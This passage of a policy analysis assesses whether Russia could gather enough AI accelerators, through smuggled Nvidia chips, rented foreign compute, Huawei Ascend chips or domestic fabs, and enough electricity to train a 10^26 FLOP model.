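Gray imports can clearly supply the first cluster. The second is harder to judge. With B300s it needs about 14,000 chips, only about 50% more than Shreya delivered, so the saying that gray trade works for thousands of chips but not for hundreds of thousands doesn't settle whether Russia could get them. The third is out of reach, since dozens of companies would each have to match Shreya's record for a year without being caught, and the frontier would have advanced by then.

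China's experience shows that a large enough buyer can get hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned AI chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a trade still worth billions of dollars in 2026.

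Russia is a much smaller buyer than China and lacks some of its advantages. Most AI servers are made in Asia, close to Chinese dealers, and some intermediaries there became important Nvidia customers. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, won Nvidia's approval within four days and grew into its largest customer in Southeast Asia. Two Chinese companies later installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. No known intermediary for Russia has had that kind of access to Nvidia. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the research group C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's defence industry could afford Western chips for individual weapons, but its civilian technology companies could not afford enough of them to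 scale up.

A large Russian buyer would also have to choose between buying secretly and buying identical hardware. The 300 suppliers Yle identified sold about $360,000 of Nvidia goods each on average, little more than the price of one of Shreya's servers. Such small sales are hard to stop, but they produce a mix of hardware that wastes capacity in training. An order for 1,740 identical servers would be easier to turn into a cluster but much easier to notice. Journalists found Shreya's exports, for example, in commercial trade databases.

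The network becomes harder to obtain as the cluster grows. Builders usually give each accelerator its own high-speed connection. With 64-port switches, about 2,000 chips can all communicate at full speed through 96 switches in two layers. A larger cluster needs a third layer, so 14,000 chips need about 1,100 switches and more than 40,000 links. Builders can use fewer switches and links if they accept slower communication. Nvidia dominates the market for the fastest type of switch, but Chinese companies make Ethernet switches that could perform much of the same function. A shortage of Nvidia switches would therefore slow a Russian cluster but not prevent it.

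Getting spare parts would be a constant nuisance. Meta blamed its accelerators for almost 60% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run, or roughly one fault a year for every ten chips. At that rate, a cluster of 14,000 chips would have about four faults a day. A restart clears many of them, but a chip that has failed permanently needs replacing, and a gray importer can't return it to Dell or Nvidia under warranty. The owner could buy perhaps 5% more servers than it needs, or use independent repairers. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found shops in China that salvage parts from dead circuit boards and repair banned graphics processors. These workarounds add to the cost, but a company with good engineers could manage them.

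Russia therefore looks able to build a cluster for one 10^26 FLOP training run through gray imports, but only with a deliberate effort that would probably need state funding. The new licensing rule makes this less likely in 2027 than it would have been in 2024.

### Would location checks stop it?

Governments could also track the chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought dealers might divert. This can expose smugglers, but it is impractical to do for every server. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed making location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. In December 2025, Nvidia described its own optional software, which lets data-centre operators see where their chips are.

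One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply 5 milliseconds after sending the number, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and could be in Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Moscow would take more than 80 milliseconds. Smugglers can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so they can't make a distant chip look close unless they extract its key.

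Such a check would do little to a chip already in Russia, because a training cluster doesn't need the internet and its owner can leave it disconnected. But it would help identify dealers who divert chips. If 1,000 servers sold to a Malaysian data centre stopped responding, Nvidia would know within days whom to refuse next time, whereas Bloomberg needed months of trade records to trace such sales. This would hurt the few large intermediaries that a big cluster depends on, but would hardly affect a company that ships once and disappears. It also wouldn't cover the H100s and H200s that makers sold without this requirement.

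### Can Russian developers rent chips abroad?

Renting chips abroad avoids customs, repairs and most of the upfront cost. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour or $350 million at $5. Buying the same capacity costs at least $1 billion. The developer only has to send its training data to the data centre and copy the finished parameters back.

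Until November 2026, American rules partly allowed Russian developers that Washington had not blocked to use advanced chips remotely. The new rule requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) discusses the rule mainly as a measure against China, but the group also includes Russia. Data centres and chip exporters must also check their customers for indirect Russian or Chinese ownership, so Russian developers can no longer legally get access through a front company in Dubai or Almaty.

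The 2023 chip rule would still apply to a Russian company that built its own data centre abroad, so doing that wouldn't help either. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that US guidance from May 2026 confirmed this. Yandex once had a large data centre in Finland, but its Dutch parent kept the site when it sold the Russian business in 2024.

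Chinese cloud companies are a more promising option, since they answer to Beijing and many already own Nvidia chips. Washington has tried to limit this route as well. Under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, exporters must give the US government a list of intended remote users in Russia and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The rule covers chips sold under licence, but it can't cover those that Chinese companies smuggled in.

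There is no good public evidence that a Russian developer has trained a large model on rented foreign accelerators. Rental leaves no customs record, so reporters would struggle to find a case like Shreya's even if one existed. A few hundred chips rented through a middleman for several months would be easy to overlook and could supply a useful share of the computing power Sber needs for its current models.

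A run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to hide. Few providers have 32,000 H100-equivalents to spare for three months, and any that did would want to know who was paying. The provider could also end the run at any time by closing the account. A developer that saved its parameters regularly could continue elsewhere, but only with another cluster of similar size.

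## Could Chinese or Russian-made chips replace Nvidia's?

In May 2026, during President Putin's visit to China, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, but he did not say which ones (Bryanski, 2026). The Tom's Hardware article *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* names Huawei's Ascend 950 as the most likely candidate. Huawei makes enough of these chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run in Russia, but it would have to supply Sber ahead of some of China's largest companies. Russian factories can't make a comparable chip and almost certainly won't by 2030.

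### What has happened since May

There is no public evidence that Huawei has delivered accelerators to Sber or signed a contract with it. In September, Gref was still blaming limited computing capacity for Russia's slow progress in AI. Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026) reports him saying that the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel. Коммерсантъ's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) adds that Gref thinks Chinese companies have no such limits on computing capacity, which is hard to reconcile with their competition for Huawei's chips.

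Other Russian companies have tested Chinese accelerators. In August 2026, the IT group Rubytech reported that Russian language models ran stably on them in one of its machines (ServerNews' *Без NVIDIA* (2026)). T1 ran more than 20 models on accelerators from several makers and compared costs (Коммерсантъ's *Т1 протестировал более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативных ускорителях Nvidia* (2026)). For assistants that search company documents, running a model on Chinese chips cost 2 to 2.5 times less than on Nvidia's, with answers of similar quality. For image recognition, the Chinese chips were competitive on price but slower.

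T1 recommends keeping Nvidia chips for training and the largest models, and moving some lighter work to other chips. It calculates that replacing one underused H100 in the cloud with a C550 from Shanghai-based MetaX can save more than 2 million rubles (about $25,000) a year.

Using Chinese chips to run models for customers could help Russian developers train new ones, even if they never trained on a Chinese chip. It would free Nvidia accelerators for training, and nobody would have to rewrite the training software. Sber would gain the most, because it has both a large service to run and a team that trains large models. When Gref referred to using Chinese chips "for GigaChat", he may have meant only running the service.

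### Huawei's two chips

Huawei builds two accelerators around the same Ascend 950 processor and gives them different memory. In Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech, the senior Huawei executive Eric Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for reading prompts and recommending products, and the 950DT as one for generating answers and training models. The table compares them with two Nvidia chips:

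| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First available | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | About 4.5 × 10^15 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fast links to other chips, both directions | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

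Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, has half the arithmetic speed of a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It compares better on memory and chip-to-chip links, although Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 have only 96 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

The 950DT may even be slower at training than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Xu said a system of 8,192 950DTs would train 17 times as fast as one with 384 910Cs. But it would have about 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about a fifth less work than a 910C. According to Epoch AI, this is because the 910C has two large pieces of silicon, many of which reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 uses smaller ones that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make with fewer defects.

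One advantage of the 950 for Sber is that it is the first Ascend chip with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware. Sber used that format at every stage of training GigaChat 3.5 and would have to go back to 16-bit training on a 910C.

Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, should arrive in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth (ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026)). In 2025, Huawei's Xu promised that the 960 would have twice the 950's computing power, which would make it about as fast as an H100.

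### Why a chip that runs a model may not train one well

A model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. Each parameter it fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the active parameters again for each token, so memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed.

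Training uses similar arithmetic to prefill but demands more of memory and the links between chips. The chip must store running statistics for every parameter, and it must also save intermediate results until it has calculated how to adjust the parameters. A chip failure is also more disruptive in training than when running a finished model, because a company running a finished model can send the query to another server.

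The 950PR could probably still train a model. It can do about 625 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. That is close to the H100's figure of about 590, and developers have trained models on H100s for years. The 950PR also has more memory than an H100 and the same fast links as the 950DT. It would train more slowly than the 950DT, but a Russian company that could get only 950PRs would have reason to try training on them.

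### Joining many weak chips

Huawei compensates for having slower chips than Nvidia mainly by connecting more of its chips closely. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, each of which can send the others a total of 900 gigabytes a second even when all are sending at once. Each chip can send only about 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack. Huawei's 2025 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs at 400 gigabytes a second each. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of these systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

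Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 950DT chips. The full system covers 1,000 square metres and has 160 cabinets, 32 of which hold only communications equipment. Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI points out that the SuperPoD differs from Nvidia's rack in more than size. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send a terabyte a second over the network, but data going to a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. The system works well only if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. This is possible with mixture-of-experts models such as GigaChat, but Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well it works.

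A SuperPoD would also be much harder to get through a middleman than Nvidia servers. A dealer can ship servers one crate at a time, but a SuperPoD buyer would probably need Huawei's engineers to install 160 cabinets of optical equipment and make them work together. A Russian company could instead buy separate Ascend servers and connect them with ordinary network switches, but it would lose the interconnect that makes up for the slow chips.

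### What leaving CUDA costs

Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin said that CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, is an industry standard that all existing language models work with. He said any alternative chip would struggle to set a new standard (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*).

Much of the code written for Nvidia's chips is easy to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a free toolkit that passes each calculation to software written for the chip. Huawei's software is called CANN, and an adapter connects it to PyTorch. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a paper on a model that reads and generates images, describes a complete move to Ascend. The team added one line of code that redirected every call meant for an Nvidia chip, so they didn't have to edit the calls one by one.

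Calculations that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's hardware are harder to move to other chips. The Lumina team had to rebuild its mixture-of-experts code with Huawei's tools because the original used a program written for GPUs. It also had to choose an attention routine that applied the model's rules exactly, and to reduce memory use, which was the main limit on training.

Sber would have more to rewrite because it wrote its own 8-bit programs, partly in CUDA, and GigaChat 3.5 uses an unusual mix of attention layers. A good team could probably finish the rewrite in a few months, but it would not be improving the next model in the meantime.

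Running the finished model also takes extra work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, examines the Huawei version of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The Huawei version is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features, so a new design like GigaChat's may need special support before it runs well.

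Huawei's Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025. With the code, Russian engineers can fix some faults themselves, which matters if sanctions discourage Huawei from sending its own staff to Moscow.

### Which large models have developers trained on Ascend?

Ascend chips can train a model of GigaChat 4's size. In 2025, Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters (39 billion active), on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation was 30%, compared with roughly 40% for Meta's Llama 3 on H100s. But Huawei designed the chips and had a strong incentive to make the project work, so an outside customer might do worse.

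DeepSeek did much worse. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with help from engineers sent by Huawei, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. This is the most relevant case for Sber because DeepSeek had Huawei's direct support and its engineers are among the best at getting performance out of limited hardware.

More recent results are better. In November 2026, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion active. It trained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Китай обучил ИИ-модель на 285 млрд параметров с помощью 8192 собственных ускорителей*). At 30% utilisation, that cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times what GigaChat 4's pretraining needed. The model uses latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Sber chose for GigaChat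 4, so Chinese engineers have already made both work on Ascend. But they used Huawei's MindSpore toolkit instead of PyTorch, so Sber couldn't simply copy their code.

Darth Sahara's *Санкции США больше не мешают масштабировать обучение моделей* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has opened a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese accelerators. The figure may be planned capacity or include cooling, since a full gigawatt of IT power would make the site one of the largest in the world. Even a fraction of that would be far larger than any known site in Russia.

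No developer is publicly known to have completed a 10^26 FLOP run on Ascend chips. Sber would be better off starting with a model the size of GigaChat 4.

### How many Ascend chips would a frontier run need?

At 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one 950DT performs about 2.3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 43,000 chips.

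That speed is 30% of the chip's 8-bit peak, which is optimistic. DeepSeek-V3's training reached only about 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak. Huawei's 30% for Pangu was a share of the 16-bit peak, which on a 950DT is presumably half as high. The table shows how much this matters:

| Chip and efficiency | Useful operations per second | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | Chips for GigaChat 4 in 90 days |
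|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT at 30% of 8-bit peak | 3 × 10^14 | 43,000 | 2,100 |
| 950DT at 17% of 8-bit peak | 1.7 × 10^14 | 76,000 | 3,700 |
| 950DT at 30% of 16-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^14 | 86,000 | 4,200 |
| 910C at 30% of 16-bit peak | 2.3 × 10^14 | 55,000 | 2,700 |
| H100 at 40% of 16-bit peak | 4 × 10^14 | 32,000 | 1,600 |

Russia would need more than five full SuperPoDs in the best case and more than ten in the worst. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 per 950DT, so the chips alone would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.7 billion. To train another GigaChat 4, Sber would need only a quarter to a half of one SuperPoD.

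### Who gets the chips that Huawei makes?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Its estimate for Nvidia is 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output divides roughly as follows:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Share needed for 43,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 6% |
| 910C | 430,000 | 10% |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 13% |

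The main limit on production is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Chinese factories are only beginning to make it in volume. Huawei has been using foreign memory that it stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei can make so many 950PRs because they use a slower, more plentiful type of memory.

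Huawei's Chinese customers want more AI chips than it can supply. ByteDance has committed to buying $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's 950PR chips, almost half of the $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba and Tencent have also placed very large orders. Chinese officials want these companies to stop relying on Nvidia, so Huawei would have trouble justifying exports of its best training chips to Russia.

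Still, 43,000 chips is only 3% of Huawei's estimated output for the year, so the domestic shortage wouldn't stop Chinese leaders from supplying Russia if they wanted to. Providing 2,100 chips for another GigaChat 4 would hardly affect Huawei's other customers. Sber might have to wait because of the shortage, but that wouldn't explain Sber getting no chips at all.

### Why China might sell

Russia has few alternatives and would probably accept poor terms. Allen Maggard, the C4ADS analyst, told Tom's Hardware that economic restrictions are "pushing Russia toward Chinese compute solutions". China supplies more than 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics, according to a Kyiv School of Economics study cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports* (2026). A company that has rewritten its software for Ascend would also find it expensive to switch to other chips.

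Huawei is seeking foreign customers. In November 2026, it and several Chinese partners started the first cluster of 950DTs, a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) project in southern China for customers abroad (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)). At $20,000 a chip, the cluster can contain at most 7,500 chips. On 30 November, Huawei's cloud division began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters overseas (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)).

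American penalties also deter Huawei less than they would most companies, because Washington has already restricted Huawei's access to US technology since 2019 and SMIC's since 2020. Western governments may also hesitate to punish important Chinese suppliers. The EU put the chipmaker Yangzhou Yangjie on its Russia sanctions list in 2026, then proposed a nine-month exemption about a month later because European carmakers were running short of chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

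### Why China might refuse

Chinese chipmakers still have a lot to lose by supplying Russia. Shagina and Kilcrease argued in *Can Russia Rebuild Its Tech Sector with China's Help?* (2022) that Beijing would gladly exploit Russia's isolation but would not risk its own access to foreign technology. Urusov recalls that in March 2022 the US commerce secretary threatened to essentially shut SMIC down if it supplied Russia. China has become more self-sufficient since then, which weakens the argument, but Huawei still uses foreign memory, and SMIC still relies on foreign machines.

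Chinese banks are more exposed to secondary sanctions than Huawei is. A Russian buyer could pay Huawei through a small bank with no American business, or pay in goods, but a billion-dollar order would be hard to hide that way. Huawei has also been cautious about Russia before. Russian media reported in 2022 that it had stopped taking new orders for network equipment from Russian telecom operators.

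Beijing also gains influence by keeping Russia short of chips. If Huawei delivered 43,000 accelerators, it could later withhold spare parts and software updates, but the cluster would keep working for some time. China would have more control if it kept the same chips in a Chinese data centre and rented them to Russia. Maggard expects the Kremlin to resist depending so completely on China, and thinks it would prefer a technology bloc that the two countries build together.

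China seems likely to let Russia have thousands of Chinese accelerators, mostly for running models and perhaps through dealers whom Huawei can disown. It is unlikely to let Russia have 43,000 950DTs in 2027, while its own companies are still waiting for theirs. A rental deal for a run the size of GigaChat 4's is more plausible than a public sale to Sber or a Russian SuperPoD. A large sale should become more likely later in the decade as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take an even smaller share of Huawei's output.

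### What can Russian factories make?

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a size in nanometres. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors fit in the same area. Russia can produce 90-nanometre chips, according to bne IntelliNews. Nvidia's H100 uses a 4-nanometre process.

Nvidia's best 90-nanometre chip, used in the GeForce 8800 GTX graphics card of 2006, had 681 million transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion. At the older chip's density, the H100's transistors would cover about 57,000 square millimetres, or nearly two of the 200-millimetre silicon wafers that Mikron, the leading Russian manufacturer, uses. The result would also be slower and use far more electricity. A modern 90-nanometre design could do AI arithmetic much better than the 2006 card, but it couldn't make up for having about a hundredth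 as many transistors as the H100.

Before it stopped supplying Russia, TSMC made almost all of the Elbrus and Baikal processors with a 28-nanometre process, and Baikal had planned a 16-nanometre server processor. In June 2022, Taiwan also banned exports of nearly all modern processors to Russia. Urusov explains that moving a design to another factory is hardly easier than starting again, because each manufacturer has its own design rules. Baikal also depends on licences from the British company Arm, and UK sanctions bar Arm from granting it new ones.

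These chips were all general-purpose processors, which run an operating system and ordinary software, rather than AI accelerators. Sber tested even the Elbrus servers and found them inadequate. In late 2025, Baikal abandoned an experiment in making its Baikal-M processor in Russia. bne IntelliNews describes this as a failed attempt at 65-nanometre production, but Baikal's chief executive said the company didn't have enough unpackaged chips to assemble, so the experiment was probably a test of packaging, which is much easier than manufacturing the chips.

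### Can Russia reach 28 nanometres by 2030?

In 2022, the Russian government set a goal of 28-nanometre production by 2030. Its more recent strategy aims for a more ambitious 14 nanometres by the same year. To get there, Russia would have to work through chip generations that took the leading manufacturers about a decade, and do so without their equipment.

The hardest machine to replace is the lithography scanner, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced scanners and can't sell them to Russia. The developer of Elbrus announced plans for a 28-nanometre factory in May 2022, but Shagina and Kilcrease noted that the plans had relied on ASML's machines.

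Russia has begun to build its own lithography machines. In 2025, the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre announced a scanner for 350-nanometre chips, a generation from the mid-1990s, and planned one for 130 nanometres in 2026. A roadmap from a Russian Academy of Sciences institute, which became public in 2025, schedules a 28-nanometre machine for between 2029 and 2032. A factory would then need several more years to install the machines and learn to make chips with few defects, so Russia will probably miss the 2030 goal if it relies on its own equipment. Used foreign machines might get it there sooner, but they need parts and service that sanctions also restrict.

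Russia's chip funding also falls short of its goals. The government plans to spend 250 billion rubles ($3.26 billion) on microelectronics from 2026 to 2028, while a single factory for the most advanced chips can cost more than $20 billion. China spent $50 billion on chipmaking in 2024, according to bne IntelliNews, and still can't match TSMC.

Even if Russia could make 14-nanometre chips, the best of them would probably be about as fast as Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which used a refined version of 16-nanometre technology. The V100 has about an eighth of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP training run would require about 257,000 V100s for 90 days. Russian engineers would also have to develop the high-bandwidth memory, the fast links and the software.

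A 28-nanometre chip could still be useful for running small models. Google's first AI accelerator, in 2015, used that process. A Russian equivalent could work in cameras, drones or government offices where buyers insist on domestic hardware, but Sber couldn't use it to train GigaChat.

### Element and Irtysh

In January 2026, Sber acquired 41.9% of Element, Russia's biggest chipmaker, whose companies include Mikron. The stake gives Sber influence over what Element develops and a source of simpler products such as bank-card chips. It doesn't bring Sber any closer to an AI accelerator, because Element still has the same old equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, Element has reportedly begun making chips in China for Chinese cars, so it too is becoming more closely tied to Chinese industry.

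A Russian company can get a modern chip under its own name more quickly by using a Chinese design. Tramplin Electronics, set up in 2025, based its Irtysh processor on one from Loongson. Irtysh is a general-purpose processor, so it could manage a server that contains accelerators but couldn't replace them. Tramplin could perhaps do the same with a Chinese accelerator design, but it would still need a factory in China willing to make the chip. It would then compete with Huawei and other Chinese companies for scarce manufacturing capacity and memory.

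A Russian-designed accelerator would face the same manufacturing problem. In December 2025, a deputy industry minister promised a roadmap for such chips by July 2026. A Russian design centre could design a plausible accelerator within a few years, but it would have no good place to manufacture it, because TSMC is unavailable and SMIC would risk American penalties.

### Could Sber show "the whole technology stack" in 2027?

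On 23 October 2026, Gref said that Sber would show the world in 2027 that a country under unprecedented sanctions can develop "the whole technology stack". ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк в 2027 году покажет, как можно развивать весь технологический стек* (2026) quotes the promise but doesn't list what the stack includes. Gref was mainly talking about Sber's business and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users), so the phrase may refer largely to software.

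The promise is believable for software, because Sber already trains its own models, writes some of its own low-level chip programs and runs its own cloud. It could well add agents and developer tools in 2027. Russian companies also assemble servers, and Sber could present one with an Irtysh processor and Chinese accelerators as a domestic system.

If the stack includes the accelerator, Sber can't keep the promise in 2027 with a chip made in Russia, because Russia doesn't have the necessary factory and nobody could build one in a year. Sber might present a Russian design manufactured in China, or a Chinese chip under a Russian brand. Either could be useful, but the Chinese government could stop the supply.

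Training a new GigaChat from scratch on Chinese accelerators in a Russian data centre would be a more meaningful demonstration. For a model like GigaChat 4, Sber would need about 2,100 to 4,200 950DT chips and most of a year to obtain them, adapt its software and complete the run. Sber could do this by the end of 2027, but there is no public sign of a delivery yet, so it is more likely to show GigaChat answering questions on Chinese chips after training it on Nvidia's.

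## Can Russia power and pay for a frontier-scale data centre?

Russia has enough electricity for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and either Sber or the state could pay for the machines. A one-gigawatt site would be much harder to pay for. It would use less than 1% of the country's electricity but cost about $38 billion at Colossus 2's prices, nearly twice Sber's yearly profit. Cheap power would barely reduce that cost.

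### How much electricity is there?

Russian power plants had a combined capacity of 271 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to TASS's *Electricity generation in Russia falls by 1.2% in 2025* (2026). Plants on the main grid produced 1,166 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, of which nuclear supplied 18.7% and hydropower 16.7%. A one-gigawatt site running all year would use 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours.

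Demand reached a record 177.5 gigawatts on 26 January 2026, according to *Энергосистемы России* (2026), a presentation by the System Operator, the company that runs the grid. The presentation puts total capacity at only 255 gigawatts, perhaps because it counts fewer plants. On either figure, capacity far exceeds peak demand, but much of the difference is unusable. Some plants are always under repair, dams can run short of water, and a surplus in one region can't reach another if the lines between them are full.

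Data centres and cryptocurrency mines had permission to draw 4.3 gigawatts in December 2025, up from 1.8 in July 2023. The System Operator divides them by grid area:

| Grid area | Connected data centres and mines (MW) | Planned, with a signed connection contract (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Siberia | 2,139 | 938 |
| Centre, including Moscow | 1,284 | 1,631 |
| Middle Volga | 396 | 129 |
| North-West | 228 | 420 |
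| Urals | 196 | 246 |
| South | 75 | 11 |
| East | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 4,325 | 3,374 |

Siberia leads because of cryptocurrency mining. By September 2026 the total had reached about 5 gigawatts, but the property consultancy NF Group counts only 1.8 gigawatts of commercial, state and corporate data centres (ServerNews). Most of those are around Moscow, close to their customers and engineers, and companies plan to build more there than anywhere else.

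### Where is the spare power?

The System Operator expects Siberia to be short of 5.4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2031 if rainfall is average, and 15.2 billion if the year is dry. Without any data centres or mines, the region would have a surplus of 6.4 billion in an average year, less than a one-gigawatt site would use. Siberia's big dams on the Angara and Yenisei rivers are still the power source usually suggested for a frontier-scale data centre, and in September 2026 the Energy Ministry said AI data centres belonged in Siberia.

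Fedor Opadchy, head of the System Operator, told reporters in October that Siberia would have spare power only if companies built the plants in the government's long-term plan (ПРАЙМ). He said the North-West and the Middle Volga could connect new data centres without new power plants. The ministry has also pointed to surpluses in the Arctic (Vedomosti). One is in the Murmansk region, where the Kola nuclear plant has long had more capacity than the lines leading south can carry.

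Timur Kotlyar, who runs the engineering company Nord Energy, estimates that Siberia could support several data centres of 100 to 200 megawatts each, or 0.6 to 1 gigawatt in all (ПРАЙМ). New power plants and lines could raise the total to between 1.5 and 2 gigawatts. His company sells power equipment to data centres, so it has no obvious reason to underestimate the capacity. By his estimate, a single site the size of Colossus 2 would need all the power Siberia can supply without new construction, and no single location there could provide it.

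A cluster for one 10^26 FLOP run is far easier to place. With new Nvidia chips, it would draw around 27 megawatts, plus perhaps a fifth more for cooling. The ministry says sites of about 30 megawatts can connect to the grid quickly, while those of 200 to 300 megawatts need much larger grid works. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, already has a data centre with a design capacity of 48 megawatts beside the Kalinin nuclear plant, north-west of Moscow. That would be enough for the cluster, but customers already use part of it, and AI servers need much more power and cooling in the same space than ordinary ones. Rosatom is also planning large data centres at other nuclear plants.

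### What stands between the power and the chips?

Grid connections are the slowest part. The national plan for 2026 to 2031 includes 69 substations and 188 power lines, one of them a 1,420-kilometre direct-current line to south-eastern Siberia. A developer that can't wait could generate some of its own power. Kotlyar recommends combining a grid connection with gas engines and batteries. Large gas turbines would be harder to get, because Western makers have left and Russian factories produce only a few a year.

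Transformers are less of a problem, since Russia makes large ones. Cooling is easier in a cold climate, but the densest AI racks need liquid cooling, which uses pumps and pipes to carry heat away from each chip. Schneider Electric, a major French supplier of data-centre equipment, sold its Russian business to local managers in 2022, but Chinese companies make suitable replacements for its equipment.

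Training depends very little on fibre connections, though answering customers' questions depends on them heavily. GigaChat 4's target of 20 trillion training tokens takes up about 80 terabytes at four bytes per token. A line carrying 10 gigabits a second could deliver that data to Siberia in 18 hours and send back the finished model in about 20 minutes. Deputy energy minister Eduard Sheremettsev named training as one of the kinds of work that might move away from the big cities (ПРАЙМ).

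The power for frontier-scale training would have to be brought to a single site. The Stolypin Institute, a Russian economic think tank, proposes building several Siberian data centres of up to 200 megawatts each and joining them in one network. That would suit a cloud provider, but the links between sites would be too slow for ordinary training.

### Mining bans and drone attacks

The government has banned cryptocurrency mining where electricity is short. ПРАЙМ's *Энергопотребление дата-центров в Сибири упало на 3,6 миллиардов кВтч* (2026) lists bans until March 2031 in much of the North Caucasus, southern Irkutsk region and most districts of Buryatia and Zabaikalye. In summer 2026 the government also banned mining in Moscow, the surrounding region and Kursk region until 2032.

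Irkutsk region has some of the cheapest electricity in Russia, which attracted so many cryptocurrency miners that the local grid ran short of power. A large data centre drawn there by the same prices would face the same shortage.

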